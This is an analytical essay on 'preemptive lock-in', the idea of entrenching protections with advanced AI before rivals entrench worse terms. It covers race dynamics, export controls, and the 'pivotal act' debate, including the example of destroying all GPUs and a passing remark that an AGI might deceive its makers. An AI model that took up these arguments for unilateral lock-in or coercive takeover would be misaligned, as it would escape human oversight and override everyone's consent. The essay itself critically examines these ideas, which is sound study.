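# Preemptive lock-in: fixing protections before others entrench something worse

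## What lock-in is and how the argument for acting first runs

Preemptive lock-in means entrenching a value, rule or distribution of power for a very long time because one expects others to entrench something worse later. The current debate concerns advanced AI, which some philosophers and AI researchers expect to give whoever leads in it unusual control over the distant future. Many people who favor preemptive lock-in have good intentions. They want to make a right, a ban or a check on power permanent, and they fear that the chance to decide what becomes permanent will pass to somebody else.

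Suppose an AI developer's best system is about six months ahead of its nearest rival's. Leads of that size do occur. Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI models, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The developer's directors believe that the rival, once it catches up, will build systems strong enough to impose its values on everyone indefinitely. They could wait and hope, or they could use their lead to impose safeguards of their own, such as a rule that no single person may ever command a nation's army and police through AI. Their systems would enforce these safeguards everywhere, and no later government, customer or board could remove them. No electorate has asked the company to do this, but the directors argue that the rival won't seek anyone's permission either.

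### The terms

Lock-in is a state in which some value, rule or distribution of power becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Definitions differ on what counts as hard to change. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines lock-in by whether anyone could still alter the key aspects of a civilisation's future. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) objects that this test depends on whose options one counts. It instead places lock-in at the moment when notable uncertainty about how some feature will turn out in the long run shrinks to a much smaller set of possibilities. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, prefers this second account because it covers rulers who could change their minds but never do. However, the second account draws no sharp line between lock-in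 and an ordinary strong influence of early events on later ones.

The first mover is the company, state or coalition that acts before its rivals to fix terms for everyone. A protection is whatever the first mover says it wants to make permanent, whether a right, a ban, a check on power or a fair decision process.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, so the feared rival may be a machine rather than a company or government. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. It could turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Suppose two developers improve at the same rate,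 seven months apart. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same seven-month lead makes the leader 2^7 = 128 times as capable. Being that much more capable does not by itself give the leader control of the world, but Forethought expects that even a small lead could soon become decisive.

One argument against any kind of lock-in is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* brought the idea of value lock-in to a wide readership. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports his advice that humanity keep its options open as far as it can. *What is lock-in*, a paper from the group Formation Research, gives the usual reason, which is that people now would be appalled if an earlier age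 had made its acceptance of slavery permanent, and later people may feel the same about values we make permanent.

### The argument in steps

With "we" standing for the would-be first mover, the argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody or something will fix lasting terms soon, whatever we do.
2. What others would fix is worse than what we would fix.
3. We can act first and make the result hold.
4. No available option is better than acting first.
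5. So we should act first.

MacAskill's book makes a similar but conditional argument in a passage that the political philosopher Eric Schliesser quotes at length in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023). "If lock-in is going to occur either way", MacAskill writes, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values over narrow ones. He does not claim that lock-in will occur either way. He adds that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better still, since flawed values would not become permanent and nobody would feel pressure to lock in their own values first. He therefore accepts something close to the inference but hopes that premise 4 is false.

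Premise 4 nearly entails the conclusion by itself. The other three premises support it by making delay look bad and action look possible. "Better" has to mean better all things considered, including any wrong in imposing terms on people who never agreed to them. Reading it as "better in its results" leaves out much of what critics dispute.

Premise 1 says that lock-in is inevitable, but people often defend a weaker claim in its place. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, but they say they are mostly making claims about feasibility, not likelihood. They also suggest why lock-in might be expected eventually. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then over a long enough period it should end up in one. That seems right, but it is much too weak to support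 premise 1. If the chance is one in a thousand per year, the probability of lock-in within T years is 1 − 0.999^T, which is 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent after ten thousand. Over the next decade, when our developer has to decide, it is about 1 per cent. Someone facing that probability has good reason to wait, learn more and let other people into the decision.

Even a high probability of lock-in within the decade would not establish premise 1, which also includes the words "whatever we do". *Beyond Existential Risk*, another Forethought paper, argues that values, institutions and the division of resources might all become locked in this century, but one can accept that and still think a treaty or a law would prevent it. The case for acting first also depends on how lock-in would happen. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that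 MacAskill mixes up two processes. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition might slowly make the fittest values the most common. Acting first is a response to the threat of a takeover. With slow selection, there is no single rival to beat, and a first mover would have to defend its terms against competitive pressure from every side.

Premise 2 is a comparison, so a first mover does not have to think its own values are perfect. It does have to compare the terms it would actually lock in, given its haste and mistakes, with a fair forecast of what the others would lock in. The premise is much easier to satisfy if the alternative is a misaligned AI with no regard for people than if it is a competing company with similar staff and politics. Forethought remarks that not locking in one's values "might seem morally reckless" to someone who fears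 a fascist takeover, then considers the same question from the point of view of a fascist who fears communism or liberal democracy. Since both may be sincere, a first mover's confidence in premise 2 is poor evidence for it.

To satisfy premise 3, a first mover must act before its rivals and make the result last. The time available may be short. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models whose weights anyone can download have lagged the leading closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A company that wanted to bind everyone would have to account for all the holders of such models as well as its one named rival.

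Even a huge early lead may not last. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *Liberalism Forever* that Rockefeller in oil and Carnegie in steel began with such leads, but the companies they built no longer dominate either world market. Defenders can reply that permanence can be reached in stages. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government sure of ten years in power uses them to secure twenty more, and uses those to secure forty. But this process preserves the government's hold on power, and a protection lasts with it only if the government still wants that protection at each step.

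Acting first must also beat every alternative, including waiting, bargaining and setting terms that expire. Premise 3 makes premise 4 harder to defend, because an actor strong enough to bind all its rivals for centuries is presumably strong enough to do something milder, such as holding them off for a few years while a wider group deliberates. A defender of the argument needs to explain why the milder course would not last. Finnveden and colleagues offer a partial explanation when they say that some degree of stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. If they are right, even keeping the future open requires someone to lock something in, and the remaining choice is how little to lock in.

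None of the premises has to be certain, and a little algebra shows how they trade off. Let A be the value of a future under our terms, B its value under a rival's terms, and O its value if it stays open, with O > A > B because the open future keeps its option value. If we wait, a rival fixes its terms with probability q, so waiting is worth qB + (1 − q)O. Acting first, with success assured, is worth A, and it beats waiting when

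q > (O − A) / (O − B).

If O, A and B are 100, 80 and 20, for illustration, the threshold is one quarter, so the argument can favor acting first even when a rival's lock-in is far from inevitable. If B is 70 because the rival is not much worse than we are, the threshold rises to two thirds.

If a failed attempt left everything as it was, a low chance of success would be a reason not to try only because of the resources the attempt takes. But suppose failure provokes the rival into locking in its terms at once. With B back at 20 and q at one half, waiting is worth 60, so acting first is better only if its chance of success is above two in three.

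### Versions of the argument

Versions of the argument differ in what the first mover fixes, who acts, and how. Goldstein and Salib divide the question of what to fix into questions about outcomes, such as which values should prevail, and questions about institutions. Unlike a full set of values, a lasting system of elections and courts leaves later people room to want things nobody now imagines. A short list of prohibitions would fix less than either. *Carving up the future*, a post from the effective altruism community, suggests that people already agree almost universally on some worlds to "lock-OUT", such as those ruled by immortal sadistic dictators.

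A single project might act first. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration. Since none exists, he says, preventing catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be at ground zero, though as his title implies, they should not go on to decide the long-term future themselves. A coalition might act instead. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, criticizes a strategy that he describes as gaining ground in American and allied circles, where it is called "entente" and, in private, "hegemony".

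Methods of lock-in range from agreement to coercion. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise win everything. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post about that paper, wants the two countries to build a joint "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". At the coercive end, Forethought imagines a dominant power that assigns an AGI to enforce a constitution and gives it the military and police means to do so.

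| Version | What the first mover fixes | Who acts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer with a six-month lead | A few protections | One company | Market or technical lead |
| Soares's emergency action | An end to the immediate danger, with lasting choices left for later | One project | Technical lead, perhaps force |
| The "entente" that Tegmark attacks | Who sets the terms afterwards | A coalition of states | Market and military lead |
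| The AGI-enforced constitution in Forethought's example | Anything from a decision process to a full set of values | One dominant state, company or coalition | Force |
| The resource deal in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* | A division of future resources | Major powers | Consent |
| The joint "consensus" superintelligence | A full set of values | Major powers | Consent |

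Objections to acting first apply to some versions more than others. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent. This is a strong objection to a company acting alone and a weaker one to a treaty among all the major powers, although future people will not have signed the treaty either. An earlier post, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022), calls it utopian to expect the great powers to agree on a permanent institution. That is a serious difficulty for versions that rest on consent, but not for a state that means to use force. The worry about slaveholders' values is a much stronger objection to fixing a whole morality than to banning world dictatorship.

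### The likeness to race logic

Race logic is the reasoning that one must hurry or take risks because a worse rival will otherwise get there first. Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members typically argue that "superintelligence is inevitable because of X" and conclude that their own group had better build it. Our developer's argument is nearly the same, with "fix lasting terms" in place of "build superintelligence." In both cases the rival can make the same argument in reverse, and each side's preparations give the other more reason to believe that somebody will act soon. This does not refute the argument, since some rivals are worse and some do arrive first. But anyone who asks for evidence when a company calls superintelligence inevitable should ask for as much, if anything more, when it calls lock-in inevitable. Lock-in is meant to prevent later correction, including correction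 of the first mover's own mistakes.

People who take the problem seriously have proposed four main responses. Some would fix a small number of protections before rivals can fix anything. Others would have a single project with safe AGI stop every other project from causing catastrophe. A third group hopes rivals will agree on terms while each is still unsure of winning. A fourth would try to keep anyone, themselves included, from locking in the future. The choice depends heavily on whether lasting lock-in is coming anyway and whether acting first makes the race worse. It also depends on whether the argument for acting first excuses power grabs, in which someone takes control that others have not granted and cannot check or take back.

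## The case for fixing protections before rivals do

In a passage that Schliesser reproduces, MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming anyway, he would push towards values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". People who want to fix a few protections before rivals fix something worse can start from this position, although MacAskill does not go as far as they do.

The conditional is hard to dispute on its own. If some set of values will become permanent whatever anyone does, the badness of permanence counts equally against every option, and the only choice left is between better and worse values. But "push towards" covers arguing, voting and campaigning as well as imposing terms on people, so a first mover who plans to use coercion needs a further argument. MacAskill also proposes making exploratory values permanent, which is unusual. They leave later people room to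 revise nearly everything else, so the world would lose much less than if it were locked into a creed.

Even a very permissive settlement gives something up, and people will disagree about its worth. In Schliesser's view, accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating people who are closed-minded or wary of moral risk, and a movement can promote open-mindedness without accepting such people. A religious community that considers the main moral questions answered would see compulsory exploration as someone else's values made permanent.

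### Why inevitability matters so much

Waiting preserves an option only for someone who will still hold it afterwards. A town that is unsure whether to demolish an old market hall normally has good reason to wait, since it can demolish the hall later but can't get it back. But if a developer will flatten the hall on Monday unless the council commits at once to a scheme that saves only the façade, the council will lose the whole building by waiting. Defenders of preemptive lock-in think humanity faces a similar choice, and that fixing a handful of protections now would save part of what it would lose if a rival acted first.

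One commenter on Schliesser's post suspected that value lock-in is "an argumentative device". Without it, the commenter thought, MacAskill could not explain why we shouldn't wait for more information and let future people shape their own lives. The comment is unkind, but it correctly identifies the role of the inevitability premise, which is to rule out the usual reply to irreversible proposals, that we should wait. A premise can legitimately do this if it is true, and a little algebra shows how much depends on its being true.

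### The break-even condition

Let b be the chance that a rival entrenches a bad outcome if we wait, and B the value of that outcome. O is the value of a future that stays open. If we act, s is the chance that we succeed, L is the value of the settlement we would entrench, and F is the value of the world after a failed attempt. Waiting has an expected value of bB + (1 − b)O, and acting has an expected value of sL + (1 − s)F. On expected value, then, we should act if

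sL + (1 − s)F > bB + (1 − b)O.

Solving for b gives the chance of a rival's lock-in above which acting is better:

b > (O − sL − (1 − s)F) / (O − B).

The simpler threshold in the previous section is the special case in which success is certain.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose the open future is worth 100, our settlement is worth 60, and both the rival's outcome and a failed attempt are worth 0. If our chance of success is 0.8, acting is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − b), where b is the chance of a rival's lock-in if we wait, so acting is better only if b exceeds 0.52. A first mover who thinks a rival's lock-in is as likely as not should therefore wait, since waiting is slightly better, at 50 to 48.

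The answer moves a good deal as L and s change. With O, B and F held at 100, 0 and 0, the chance of a rival's lock-in must exceed these figures before acting is better:

| Value of our settlement (L) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 95 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Two people who agree completely about the rival can still disagree about whether to act, because one of them has a higher opinion of the proposed settlement or of the chance of achieving it. Someone in the bottom right corner would act on a 6 per cent risk, while someone in the top left would still be waiting at 79 per cent.

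When a failed attempt simply leaves the rival to do its worst, so that F equals B, the condition has a neater form:

s × (L − B) / (O − B) > 1 − b.

The fraction on the left is the share of the value at stake that our settlement would save, and the right-hand side is the chance that the future stays open if we do nothing. In the example, our settlement would save 60 per cent of that value and we have an 80 per cent chance of achieving it, so the left-hand side is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

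If the inevitability premise is strictly true, b is 1 and the right-hand side is zero. Any settlement better than the rival's then passes, even one that is barely better and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. If b is 0.9 instead, a settlement worth 60 needs a chance of success above one in six. That threshold is low, but it can still rule out reckless plans, and people who treat "very likely" as "inevitable" remove it.

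As in the simpler version, the threshold rises if the rival's settlement is less bad. If that settlement and a failed attempt are both worth 40, b must exceed about 0.73. F can also be lower than B, for instance if the attempt starts a war. If F is −50 and the other figures return to their original values, acting is worth 38 and the threshold rises from 0.52 to 0.62.

b is the chance of a *bad* lock-in by someone else, given that we wait and do whatever else we sensibly can. It is easy to confuse this with the chance of any lock-in at all. Someone who thinks a lasting settlement is 90 per cent likely, but expects half of such settlements to come out of a broad and decent agreement, should put b at 0.45. The remaining 0.55 is a mixture of open futures and decently settled ones, worth somewhat less than 100.

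The condition also compares acting now with never acting, but a first mover can usually act later instead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival moves within the next year and leaves us with nothing. Acting now is worth 48. Waiting a year and then acting is worth 0.9 × sL, using the values of s and L at that time, so waiting is better if sL has risen above about 53. If s is still 0.8, the settlement would have to improve from 60 to about 67, which a year of consultation and argument might well achieve. But if the lead has shrunk and s has dropped to 0.6, the settlement would have to reach 89. The argument for acting *now* therefore requires a shrinking lead as well as a dangerous rival, and an actor whose lead is growing can wait.

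This suggests that a defender should propose fixing few protections, so that L stays near O, in cases where the attempt is likely to work and the rival's victory would be close to worthless. These aims conflict. A permanent ban on one-person rule through AI fixes very little, but enforcing it requires someone able to defeat every would-be dictator for as long as the ban lasts. An enforcer that strong could choose to fix much more, and a prudent estimate of L has to allow for that chance.

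### The version for states

Most people who make this argument publicly apply it to countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of it in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and expected automated AI research to compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage, and could let a dictator make his rule permanent. He concluded that the United States and its allies had to secure their laboratories against theft and keep a healthy lead over China. They could spend part of that lead on safety, and could offer China terms once the lead was plain to everyone. In the notation above, he was arguing that b was high and B dreadful, and that a lead would raise s.

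The same year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy". He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI for military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that support its effort to promote democracy (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, even the worst adversaries would eventually do better to give up competing than to fight a superior foe.

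Amodei hopes that the democracies could turn their temporary superiority into "a durable advantage" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when many people believed that liberal democracy had won for good. This comes close to preemptive lock-in, but it would make the position of a group of countries durable, and the protections he cares about would still depend on those countries remaining democratic. He says the struggle inside each country would still be open, though he is hopeful about it.

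In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that AI makes autocracy more dangerous than before. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that check. He also worries that AI-driven AI research could give whoever is ahead a runaway advantage. In his view, a balance of power might not keep everyone safe, because evenly matched powers could each still crush their own populations, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He calls stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if the democracies stopped.

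That last claim is an inevitability premise, but it only concerns the building of powerful AI. He tries to get from there to a permanent autocracy with his arguments about loyal machines and runaway leads. These arguments give good reason to think B would be very low, but less reason to think b is high, since a government may be able to entrench itself at home without being able to fix terms for the world. If China's rulers could entrench themselves permanently in China but nowhere else, an entente that stayed ahead abroad would protect everyone except the people in China.

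Amodei also thinks democracies might use these tools against their own citizens. He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses. He lists AI companies, including his own, among the actors to worry about. These concessions matter for L because a coalition that won the contest and then lost its own checks on power would have entrenched something much like the outcome it feared.

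Later in 2026, Amodei restated the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and paid more attention to members' obligations. Countries in the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and keep safeguards against it. They would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries with other traditions could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Of Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's proposals, this one contains the most recognizable protection, a shared ban on AI-powered repression that states would accept by joining. But countries outside the coalition would still face considerable pressure to join, because Amodei wants staying out to become steadily less attractive.

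MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) lists ways to stop autocracies from dominating the world after AGI. Democracies could speed up their AI development by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers while keeping safety measures. They could slow autocracies down with targeted export controls and security strong enough to prevent model theft. The United States could decline to build massive data centers in autocratic countries. He also lists treaties, including one between the United States and China, and credible American promises to share benefits and respect other countries' sovereignty, which would give others less reason to race.

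MacAskill gives more weight than Amodei to the danger of a single winner. He wants to stop *any* one country from dominating, since even a democracy could well become autocratic once its rulers no longer need human workers and soldiers. He would therefore consider a multilateral AGI project, or a larger role for other democracies in making chips. He classes all these measures as ways to keep options open, but warns that many of them could contribute to an international arms race, depending on how governments carry them out. Tegmark goes further and rejects the entente as contrary to American security interests.

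### Whether anyone has a long enough lead

Acting first requires a large enough lead that lasts long enough. Amodei compares a contest with a country three years behind in AI to World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from his company, Anthropic, urges the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, and puts the present American lead at several months or more. Epoch AI's average of seven months is consistent with that. Seven months is about a fifth of the lead in Amodei's comparison and roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the one Anthropic wants.

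It is unclear what anyone could fix in seven months. Governments founded Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites, on interim agreements. According to Forethought's history of the project, they waited five years before negotiating definitive agreements, which took another four years to come into force, even though most of the states were friendly and were negotiating only about satellites. A first mover that relied on force could skip the negotiation, but it would have to build a means of enforcement that reached every country before its rivals understood what was happening. MacAskill thinks such a project is unlikely to stay hidden, given how well governments spy on each other.

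Seven months might be plenty during an intelligence explosion, but that would also be the worst time to draft anything permanent. The leader's staff would be choosing terms meant to last centuries while their own systems changed faster than they could study them, so a larger s would come with a less certain L.

The American government is trying to make the lead longer. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries' data centers, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this gap in American chip controls. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, describes its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license for advanced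 chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there may be diverted elsewhere, though it exempts many transactions with American-owned customers.

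The rule may matter a good deal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, the route the rule now restricts. But the rule is only weeks old, and chip policy has changed direction within the year. In January, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that the United States was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. The next change of policy can shorten a lead that depends on an interim rule, so such a lead is a poor basis for terms that are supposed to last centuries.

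The American advantage is largest in chips. Anthropic cites one estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and another that the United States would have about 11 times as much as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Yet Chinese models are only seven months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to the world-class talent in Chinese laboratories, and otherwise to smuggling, offshore data centers and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models.

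It is harder to tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called it the "back door" on which China's laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that spares them investing in their own data pipelines. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how much distillation contributed compared with smuggled or rented chips. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it competes with the companies it accuses. If distillation explains most of the catching up, a crackdown could make a lead of 12 to 24 months achievable. If the gap has narrowed mostly because Chinese researchers are good and following costs less than leading, a crackdown will achieve less. The next year's figures may not show which explanation is right, since the chip rule and any new measures against distillation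 could each widen the gap.

Distillation is a problem for the first mover even if it explains only a small part of how rivals catch up. A company that sells access to its best model gives rivals outputs they can use to train their own. It could keep the model to itself, but it would give up revenue and the worldwide adoption that Anthropic also wants for American AI. Anyone who hopes to stay far enough ahead to set lasting terms therefore has a reason to be secretive, which makes it harder for others to judge whether those terms are good.

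The American lead over China does not belong to any one company, either. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States that could make models near the frontier. Our developer, six months ahead of its nearest rival, would be unusually well placed, and that rival might also be American. For the lead over China to count as a lead for "us", those companies and their government would have to agree on which protections to fix, within the same few months they hoped to use for fixing them.

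Whoever leads in AI would also want to use that lead to develop it more carefully. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, almost nothing would hold either side back, so he values a lead partly because it allows restraint. Forethought likewise says that a country well ahead could stop and start its AI development, or go slower throughout. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes Amodei's admission that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. If the lead is seven months and safety work takes five, two months remain to design protections for the whole world, win consent or build the means of coercion, and make the protections impossible to undo. A seven-month lead could be enough for narrower measures, such as conditions on who may buy chips or standards for joining a coalition, but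 a later government could revise all of these.

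## The case for one project stopping all others

A six-month lead, like our developer's, is probably too short to design permanent protections and impose them on the world, but it might be long enough to stop everybody else. Some people who work on AI safety think the first project with safe AGI should use it for that. They call an action that stops every other project from causing catastrophe a pivotal act. They usually fear a misaligned AI more than a foreign government, and some of them dislike lock-in as much as its critics do.

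The term "pivotal act" comes from a 2015 article on Arbital, an online reference site, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022). It caught on after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's organization, released a series of conversations in 2021. Arbital's definition covers any action that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", so a good treaty could count, but people who argue about pivotal acts nearly always imagine one project stopping others that have not agreed to stop.

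### Why one safe project would not be enough

Suppose our developer builds an AGI that harms nobody. Its nearest rival is still only six months behind, and more projects follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leader gains the ability to destroy the world, five other actors will have it too. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, so weaker and weaker groups would catch up. He thinks that even an agreement among all the big developers to hold back would only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

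One careful project doesn't reassure him, because other projects could still kill everyone. To use invented numbers, suppose five other projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance per year of releasing an AI that did so. Humanity's chance of surviving would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent, over one year and about half of one per cent over ten. If regulation cut each project's annual risk to 1 per cent, the ten-year figure would rise to about 60 per cent, assuming no new projects start.

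Yudkowsky denies that any use of AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop the other projects. A sponge is safe, he remarks, but building one does nothing about the next developer. He argues that nobody can stop the other projects today because the people running them do not want to stop and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. An AI that could overcome their resistance would have to do things its makers could not work out, so it could not be assumed safe on the grounds that it was weak. He gives the example of a language model that posts scientifically literate arguments online to improve public debate, which he thinks would be "cool" but would not prevent anything.

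His usual example of a strong enough act is destroying all GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He says he does not advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He adds that every pivotal act he knows of is something people are currently unwilling to discuss.

Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts assumes that other actors' attitudes will not change. If a frightening demonstration could change what governments want, then a fairly weak AI and several alarmed governments might together achieve what the AI could not achieve alone. Much of the later disagreement is about how likely that is.

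### Stopping others without choosing for them

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares accepts that a small group may have to perform a pivotal act, but he doesn't think it should decide how the future goes. He wants the group to end the immediate danger, then hand the question of what to do with the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth, without making any lasting decisions in between. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had made their morals permanent two thousand years ago. He thinks a company or nation that fixed its own values today would be committing a similar tragedy.

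If a group could keep these jobs apart, the plan would do well on the break-even condition. L, the value of what the first mover entrenches, would be nearly as high as O, because people would lose little besides the freedom to build dangerous AI. Of the unilateral versions, this one would take the least from other people. But it is hard to see how a group could stop every other AI project in the world and then have no further power over anyone.

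A commenter on a related post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked what the group would do the day after stopping the other projects. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would start rebuilding whatever it had destroyed. To prevent this, the group would need an AI able to defeat all their armed forces, and would more or less have to become the government or control the existing ones. Other commenters suggested acts that might provoke governments less. But to enforce a ban on dangerous AI, the group would still have to decide which research is dangerous, how much computing power a hospital or university may own, and what happens to people who disobey. Each decision would shape the future a little, and the group would keep making them for as long as the emergency lasted.

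The group would also decide when the emergency was over. Soares wants no lasting decisions until then, and he expects that the reflection afterwards could be quite short if trustworthy AI systems did much of the thinking. But a group that had come to like its position would have a motive to keep finding new dangers, and a conscientious group might sincerely find them. The group could promise to hand over power on a certain date, but nobody could hold it to the promise, because the pivotal act works by leaving nobody strong enough to resist.

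Soares is optimistic for several reasons. Science has a good record on hard problems, and people could take their time without the threat of imminent destruction. Alignment researchers have already made some progress on how to pass the decision on. A team that solved alignment would have shown unusual competence and sanity, and he expects a team with those qualities to be willing to give up the power. As far as he knows, all the serious researchers are already trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future.

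That last observation is some evidence about the researchers Soares knew in 2022, but weaker evidence about the directors who employ them, or about a government that took over the project when it saw what the AI could do. Solving alignment also takes a different virtue from giving up control of the world, and his claim that the two go together rests mainly on his impression of his colleagues.

A commenter on Soares's post also objected that no neutral procedure exists for letting values develop. People who reflect on their values can reach many different conclusions, depending on where they start and how they reflect, so whoever picks the procedure influences the result. The commenter accepted this but wanted Soares to admit it. A reply suggested that people would largely agree on important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and could live differently where they disagreed. The objection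 doesn't defeat Soares's plan, since an imperfect procedure that people can later amend is still far better than a permanent creed. But the group would still be setting at least the initial procedure for everybody, at a time when nobody could refuse.

### Critch's reply

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) reports hearing the same argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking. He sets it out in three steps.

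1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end and cause human extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to build the means of destroying the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that in the second he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". With his wording, the two steps imply that somebody should stop dangerous projects, but not who should. Step 3 follows only if one adds the premise that nobody except the first group can or will stop them.

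He thinks that missing premise is false. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who did not believe such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Critch had accepted too much. One asked why a leading safe project could not protect people from the others by strengthening their defenses, deterring attacks and helping rivals to coordinate. This commenter later noted that a project that spends time on safety may fall behind less cautious ones, which seriously limits the idea. Another reader thought Critch had misdiagnosed his opponents, who knew outside help was possible but were far more pessimistic than he was about getting it. This reader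 argued that telling them that stopping dangerous AI is the United Nations' job is no use if they have no way to make the United Nations care.

Critch's other objection is that merely intending to shut everyone else down does harm, even if it never happens and regardless of how persuadable governments are. A company with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world. They will distrust neighboring institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. As the company grows, its staff will begin to suspect new colleagues who do not share the mission. If the company obtains a powerful technology, staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

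Competitors will hear about the plan too, for instance from people who change jobs. They will then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and to see AI development as a winner-take-all contest. Critch expects them to become more desperate and take more risks. Preparing to prevent the bad outcome therefore raises b, the probability in the break-even condition that someone else brings it about. A first mover who assumes that b doesn't depend on its own plans will overestimate how much it gains by planning to act.

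Critch still thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he rejects the idea that AGI companies should be the ones planning to build that capability. He also points out that a company using AGI in this way would be trusting a system that might be deceiving it.

Yudkowsky replied that an international shutdown capability sounded impossible in real life. He challenged Critch to first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them), which should be far easier. Critch conceded that an outside observer might agree with Yudkowsky about the odds, but thought giving up on mainstream institutions was unproductive.

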